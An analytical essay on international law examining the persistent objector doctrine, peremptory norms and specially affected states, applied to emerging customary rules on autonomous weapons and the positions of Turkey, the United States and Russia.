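To escape the rule under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 15, a state must object while the rule is still forming, express the objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it. The Commission calls these requirements stringent.

Timing is the hardest to judge, because no one announces when a custom forms. According to the *Summary record of the 24th meeting* (2018), a delegate to the General Assembly's legal committee raised the concern that, if custom can form quickly, an objecting state may not know its deadline. The Commission's practical answer is that a state is safest if it objects as early as possible.

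The objection must show unambiguously that the state rejects the rule or does not intend to be bound by it. Words are enough, so the state does not have to build or use an autonomous weapon to preserve its position. But it must communicate the objection to other states, so a classified opinion by its defence ministry's lawyers would not count.

The state must also repeat its objection, both before and after the rule forms, whenever silence would suggest that it had dropped the objection. It need not answer every speech, especially if others know its position well, but its statements as a whole must be "without significant contradictions". If it abandons the objection after the rule has formed, the rule binds it, and objecting again will not exempt it.

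### Two judgments and a long dispute

The persistent objector doctrine appeals to lawyers who think states choose their own obligations. Yeini (2022), in *Persistent Objector Doctrine*, traces it to states' freedom of choice. The International Court of Justice has given the doctrine little support in its case law, mainly in two judgments from the early 1950s.

The *Asylum* case of 1950 arose after the Peruvian politician Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre took refuge in Colombia's embassy in Lima following a failed rebellion. Colombia claimed that Latin American custom allowed it to make a decision, binding on Peru, that his offence was political and he qualified for asylum. The Court found the practice too inconsistent to prove such a custom. It added that, even if the custom existed, Colombia could not invoke it against Peru, which had repudiated it by not ratifying the treaties that contained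 the rule.

The Court reasoned similarly a year later in the *Fisheries* case between Britain and Norway. It found no general ten-mile limit for the mouths of bays, and said that such a limit would not apply to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to its coast.

In both cases the Court had already rejected the alleged rule, so it did not need the exemption. Green, in *Persistent Objector Teflon?*, a chapter on the doctrine and human rights, therefore treats the two passages as *obiter dicta*, remarks unnecessary to the decision. The *Asylum* passage also sets a low standard for objection. If failing to ratify a treaty were enough, most states could claim to have objected to many customary rules. Under the Commission's stricter test, refusing to join a treaty on autonomous weapons would not by itself make a state a persistent objector.

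Scholars have disagreed for forty years about whether the persistent objector doctrine matters in practice. Ted Stein found in a 1985 article that nearly everyone accepted it but that states had hardly ever relied on it. He expected them to use it more as they made more law at large conferences, where they can see a rule forming. Jonathan Charney, writing the same year, was more sceptical and thought that objectors usually give in to pressure once a rule has formed, as the states that insisted on a three-mile territorial sea did. Patrick Dumberry argued in 2010 that the doctrine is also incoherent. If custom rests on consent, a new state should be able to reject rules that formed before it existed, but lawyers do not generally allow this.

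Green concedes that states use the doctrine less than one might expect, but concludes that it is real. The Commission goes further, describing it as "not infrequently invoked and recognized" in case law and elsewhere. These views can be reconciled, because a government can invoke an argument often without winning a case on it. Charney's point about pressure to conform seems right for the territorial sea, where an objector met foreign ships and fishing boats every day. An army that hides how its weapons select targets would face much less pressure.

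Stein's prediction fits military AI well. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, so a government can hardly claim it had no warning that a rule might form, and it has had many chances to object on the record.

### Rules that no objector can escape

Persistent objection does not exempt a state from a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), a rule from which no state may depart. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the international community of states "as a whole" must accept both the rule and its peremptory status. The chairman of the committee that drafted the convention said that "as a whole" meant a large majority, so one state cannot block such a norm.

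The standard example is South Africa, which for decades objected to the emerging ban on apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white rule, usually by arguing that the matter was its own affair. Other governments did not accept that its objections made apartheid lawful, and most lawyers explain this by the peremptory status of the ban on racial discrimination. Green points out that no state has sustained an objection to a peremptory norm in the long run.

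The United States tested the limit in two cases on the execution of people for crimes they had committed before the age of eighteen. In *Roach and Pinkerton* (1987), the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights agreed that the United States had objected persistently enough to escape an ordinary customary ban. It then found that a peremptory norm forbade executing children, but that states had not yet settled on eighteen as the age limit. The executions therefore did not breach that norm. (The commission still found violations of an inter-American declaration of rights.)

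The second case concerned Michael Domingues, whom Nevada had sentenced to death for two killings he committed at sixteen. In 2002 the commission found that the ban on executing people for crimes committed before the age of eighteen had become settled and peremptory, so no objection, "persistent or otherwise", could exempt the United States. The United States continued to permit such executions until 2005, when its Supreme Court held that the US Constitution forbade them.

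Green thinks the execution of juvenile offenders is plainly wrong, but he doubts that states had accepted the ban as peremptory. He argues that the commission could have relied on a simpler point: American objections were inconsistent, since federal law already set the minimum age at eighteen and the United States had ratified the Fourth Geneva Convention without a reservation to its similar age limit. The commission mentioned this but did not base its decision on it. Green's approach is better for the law as a whole, because courts make the category of peremptory rules less credible when they declare a rule peremptory to defeat an inconvenient objector.

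Green criticises some writers' claim that the whole of IHL is peremptory, which would have defeated any objection by the nuclear powers. The narrower claim that the basic rules of IHL are peremptory has more support. The International Law Commission included them in a list of peremptory norms in 2022. If the ban on attacking civilians is among those rules, no state can escape it by objecting to its application to AI. But the Commission's list does not establish that a requirement of human control, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, or a duty to review new weapons is peremptory. States would have to accept each of these first as custom and then as a rule that allows no exceptions.

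### Who is specially affected by military AI?

A few states could also stop a rule from forming if a court considers them "specially affected". The International Court of Justice introduced the phrase in the 1969 North Sea case, when it required the practice behind a new rule to include that of states "whose interests are specially affected". For the seabed, these were plainly the coastal states, since landlocked states have no continental shelf to divide. Weapons affect states in different ways, because some build or use them and others are attacked with them.

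The United States has read the doctrine of specially affected states in a way that favours experienced military powers, as in its 2006 reply to the Red Cross study. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor, criticised this reading in a 2018 article. He argued that the United States had used the doctrine to claim a privileged role for itself and other powerful states, though nothing in the Court's wording confines it to them. A country that other states attack with drones can also be specially affected by a rule on drones.

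Judge Shahabuddeen had made a related argument in the nuclear case. He thought that which states were affected depended on the consequences of using the weapon, not on who owned it. Since nuclear war could destroy every state, he considered all of them equally affected. The argument applies only partly to AI, because an autonomous drone threatens only the people within its reach.

Makers of military AI include the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Turkey, and recent users include Russia, Ukraine and Israel. The states attacked with it are a different group, although Ukraine belongs to all three. Libya has mainly been a target. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters, but they did not establish that the drones had chosen their targets without a human.

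Delegations made similar arguments about who should shape a treaty at the September 2026 meeting that prepared the CCW's Review Conference. The Philippines said that the subject concerns everyone and that states should not leave it mainly to "the great military powers", according to the United Nations transcript. Singapore argued that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities did not join.

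Heller's reading of the phrase is better, but Singapore's point still matters for state practice. Only a state that has autonomous weapons, or could easily get them, can show restraint by not using them against people. Other states can protest when these weapons are used, and their protests are evidence of what they accept as law, but protest cannot replace restraint by the states able to use them. A customary ban therefore needs support from some of the states that make or use these weapons.

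The same reasoning limits what those states can achieve alone. If they claimed that custom positively permits a machine to choose people to kill, the countries attacked with such machines would be specially affected too, and their protests would count heavily against the claim. The Court's phrase also gives no single power a veto, because it requires the practice to include that of specially affected states but does not require all of them to agree.

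### Turkey: a reservation about custom

Turkey, the United States and Russia have all resisted binding rules, but that does not necessarily make them persistent objectors. A persistent objector must reject the customary rule itself, and a state may oppose a treaty, or the forum where a rule is being discussed, while still accepting the rule.

Much of what the three governments have said is available in transcripts that the UN makes by automatic speech recognition and does not treat as official records. Small errors in them can change the legal meaning of a statement. In the transcript of the preparatory meeting, for example, the GGE's chair describes a requirement of "controlling human judgment", whereas the agreed text requires "control and human judgment". Written statements are more reliable evidence where they exist.

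Turkey made the most careful statement of the three on 4 September 2026, hours before the GGE adopted its final report. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said it would join the consensus because it regarded the text as a "technical reference" that created no new obligations. It denied that its consent acknowledged any settled custom. It also said it understood the references to control and human judgment to add nothing to existing IHL and not to require constant direct human control over a weapon.

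Turkey asked for the statement to appear in writing on the convention's website, and the chair agreed. UNODA also lists a Turkish working paper among the documents for the 2026 sessions. A court would give such written texts more weight than a transcript of published audio that the UN has since cut from over three hours to nine minutes.

The transcript does match written evidence of how Turkey treats custom in other fields. Speaking for Turkey at talks on crimes against humanity in January 2026, Uraz (2026) objected to relying on the definition in the International Criminal Court's statute. Turkey was reluctant to say how far the definition reflected custom because more than a third of UN members had not joined the statute. In 2025 Turkey attached a reservation to a declaration on Israel because it cited the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye signs Hague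 Group declaration on Palestine*. Turkey has not joined the convention because of its dispute with Greece over the Aegean.

Turkey's main concern seems to be that treaties it has not joined could bind it through custom. It opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, since it said the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. But it wants the talks to continue under the CCW by consensus.

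It is less clear whether Turkey objects to a customary rule. A state can deny that a rule is settled without refusing to be bound if it forms. The Commission requires an objector to reject the rule unambiguously, so the statement looks more like a refusal to supply evidence for the rule than a persistent objection.

An objection would also come too late for some of the paragraphs. Turkey's list of mandatory paragraphs includes 31, 32 and 34. The ICRC described paragraphs 31 to 34 of the July draft as prohibitions, and it regards the central ones as applications of the old ban on indiscriminate attacks. If the ICRC is right, those central paragraphs already bind Turkey.

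The statement helps Turkey most on the fourth candidate rule, legal review of new weapons. That duty is probably not yet custom, Turkey is not party to Additional Protocol I, and it said specifically that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations. If Turkey repeated this and added that it would not accept a wider customary duty, it would have a good claim to an exemption. Its remark on human judgment helps it much less, because Turkey said that the references to human judgment go no further than existing IHL, which implied that existing IHL already contains something similar.

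### The United States: against UN control

The United States opposed the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in the military domain, as well as a separate resolution on autonomous weapons. In its written *Explanation of vote* on the military AI resolution that year, it said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared that the resolution would start a global regime with central control over the technology and over American forces, but it welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN.

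In this document, the diplomats objected to a forum and to international regulation through it. They did not mention custom, deny that IHL applies, or reject a duty of human judgment. If the United States later claimed to be a persistent objector to such a duty, the document would give that claim little support.

They also praised American policy as the "gold standard" and pointed out that their military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Domingues*, the inter-American commission treated a domestic age limit as a sign that the United States recognised the international one. On that reasoning, the Pentagon's directive on human judgment would weaken an American objection to a rule requiring such judgment. But the reasoning is weak for a policy directive, since a state may hold itself to a higher standard than the law requires without accepting that standard as law.

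American statements in Geneva are better evidence of an objection. The Lieber Institute reported that the US delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026. That refusal was clear, public and early, and the delegation had also opposed fixed standards of control the year before.

Six months later, at the preparatory meeting, the United States praised the GGE for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment in upholding compliance with IHL", according to the United Nations transcript. An opponent could call this a significant contradiction. An American lawyer could plausibly answer that the delegation had objected to *human* control in March, and that in the September text "human" describes only the judgment. But an objection that depends on the position of one adjective is ambiguous. If Washington wants an exemption from a duty of human control, it should state its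 objection again.

The United States has opposed a treaty much more consistently. In December 2021, under President Biden, it joined Japan and other countries in blocking progress towards binding measures at the previous Review Conference (The Japan Times, 2021). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the watered-down result of November 2026 to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

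One American proposal could help a customary rule to form. At the preparatory meeting, the United States suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they carry out their IHL obligations when using autonomous weapons. India made a similar proposal. Such exchanges would reveal hidden practice, and a government that described a human check as one of its IHL obligations would also show that it accepts the check as law.

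### Russia: existing law is enough

At the same meeting, Russia defended its view that existing law is enough by arguing that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Reuters also reported in March that Russia and the United States oppose new binding instruments because they consider existing law sufficient (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*), so the transcript is not the only evidence of this position.

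Russia opposes a treaty and the use of any forum other than the CCW. It also comes closest of the three to rejecting a new customary rule, because the "additional restrictions or prohibitions" it considers unnecessary could include an unwritten ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A careful court might still find the objection incomplete, since Russia said that such a rule was unnecessary but did not say that it would refuse to be bound. Russia could complete the objection with a one-sentence statement that it would not be bound.

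Russia could hardly claim to reject every duty of human control, because it has called such control an important element in complying with IHL. But it also insists that each state may choose the form of control, which would support an objection to a detailed standard, such as a duty to keep an operator able to stop a weapon in flight.

The statements and votes so far would give the three governments rather different positions if a customary rule formed.

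| Candidate rule | Turkey | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing IHL applies | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Human judgement and control | Objects to constant direct control | Accepts judgment; objection to human control now unclear | Accepts control; objects to a fixed form |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Opposes a treaty | Opposes a treaty | Opposes new prohibitions in general |
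| Legal review of new weapons | Promising basis for an exemption | No clear objection; reviews weapons as policy | Already bound by Additional Protocol I |
| Only humans decide on nuclear launch | Has no nuclear weapons | Opposed a UN resolution; promises human control as policy | Opposed a UN resolution; no comparable promise |

### When opposition defeats a rule

These records matter more for stopping a rule than for escaping it. The three states are important makers or users of military AI, and several others, including Israel and India, also resist new binding rules. Such a group probably does not need the persistent-objector doctrine to avoid a ban on targeting people, because a court is unlikely to find a general rule without the group's practice. The nuclear powers' rejection of the treaty banning nuclear weapons serves a similar purpose. Opposition to a modest duty of human judgement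 is much weaker, because all three states joined the consensus in September and none rejected a human role altogether.

States that favour limits also have to protect their legal position. At the preparatory meeting, Brazil complained that the final text did not recognise existing IHL obligations, in particular the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Panama said no one could read the elements as incompatible with existing duties. Such statements make it harder for an opponent to argue later that everyone had accepted the weaker wording as a full account of the law.

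If the main powers remain opposed, supporters could still develop a "particular" custom, which the Commission recognises as binding only among a limited group of states. Such customs are mostly regional, but the Commission sees no reason in principle why states linked by a common cause could not develop one. Latin American countries, for instance, could come to treat a ban on targeting people as law among themselves. The test is stricter than for general custom, because each state in the group must have accepted the practice as law. The rule would also not bind states outside the group, including those whose armies are most likely to use the weapons.

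### States that acquire the weapons later

Most states do not have advanced autonomous weapons today, but many will buy them within a few years. Under Conclusion 15, a state that says nothing while a rule forms cannot exempt itself by objecting when it signs its first contract for these weapons. The rule already binds it, even though it had no practical reason to take a position earlier.

A state's exemption does not pass to the countries that buy its weapons. Suppose a customary duty to review weapons forms, and Turkey escapes it through persistent objection. A country that bought Turkish drones and had never objected itself would still have to review them. The buyer might find this difficult, since Turkey has said that the GGE report does not require anyone to share source code or training data.

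Requiring states to object while a rule is still forming favours governments with large legal departments, which can object early as a precaution. Small delegations may not notice that a rule is forming, as the cyber talks showed. But allowing later objections would be worse, because any state could exempt itself when it acquired the weapon, and a customary ban would bind only the states without it.

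### Leaving a rule after it has formed

In a 2010 article, *Withdrawing from International Custom*, the American law professors Curtis Bradley and Mitu Gulati questioned why a state may leave many treaties but can never leave a customary rule. They found that some older writers, including the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, thought states could withdraw from certain customs if they gave notice. Bradley and Gulati proposed reviving this right for some rules, though not for peremptory norms. A right to leave could make governments less afraid of letting a rule form, and it would let latecomers opt out, which they cannot do now.

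Lea Brilmayer and Isaias Yemane Tesfalidet replied in 2011 that the comparison with treaties is mistaken. A state that leaves a treaty usually relies on an exit clause that the other parties accepted in advance, but custom has no such clause.

The ICRC's model for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people is the treaty on anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave that treaty because of the threat from Russia. They could leave six months after giving notice, unless they were at war when that period ended. A customary ban on autonomous weapons would bind states permanently, so governments that face a threat on their border may resist it more strongly than they would resist a treaty.

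That is a fair argument for putting new weapons bans in treaties, but a poor one for a general right to withdraw from customary law. States would be most tempted to withdraw just before a war, when the people the rule protects need it most. Under the 1949 Geneva Conventions, a state that tries to leave during a conflict remains bound until peace. Even after leaving, it must respect the principles that follow from custom, humanity and public conscience, so the drafters evidently assumed that custom would still bind a state that had left the treaty.

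The Commission's conclusions contain no right of withdrawal, and states have not adopted the proposal for one. A state that wants to escape an established rule has to claim a new exception and persuade other states to accept it. The International Court of Justice recognised in the Nicaragua case that custom can change this way. A government could, for instance, announce that its autonomous weapons may attack soldiers without human judgement whenever an enemy jams its communications. If other states protested, the old rule would stand and the government would have admitted to breaking it.
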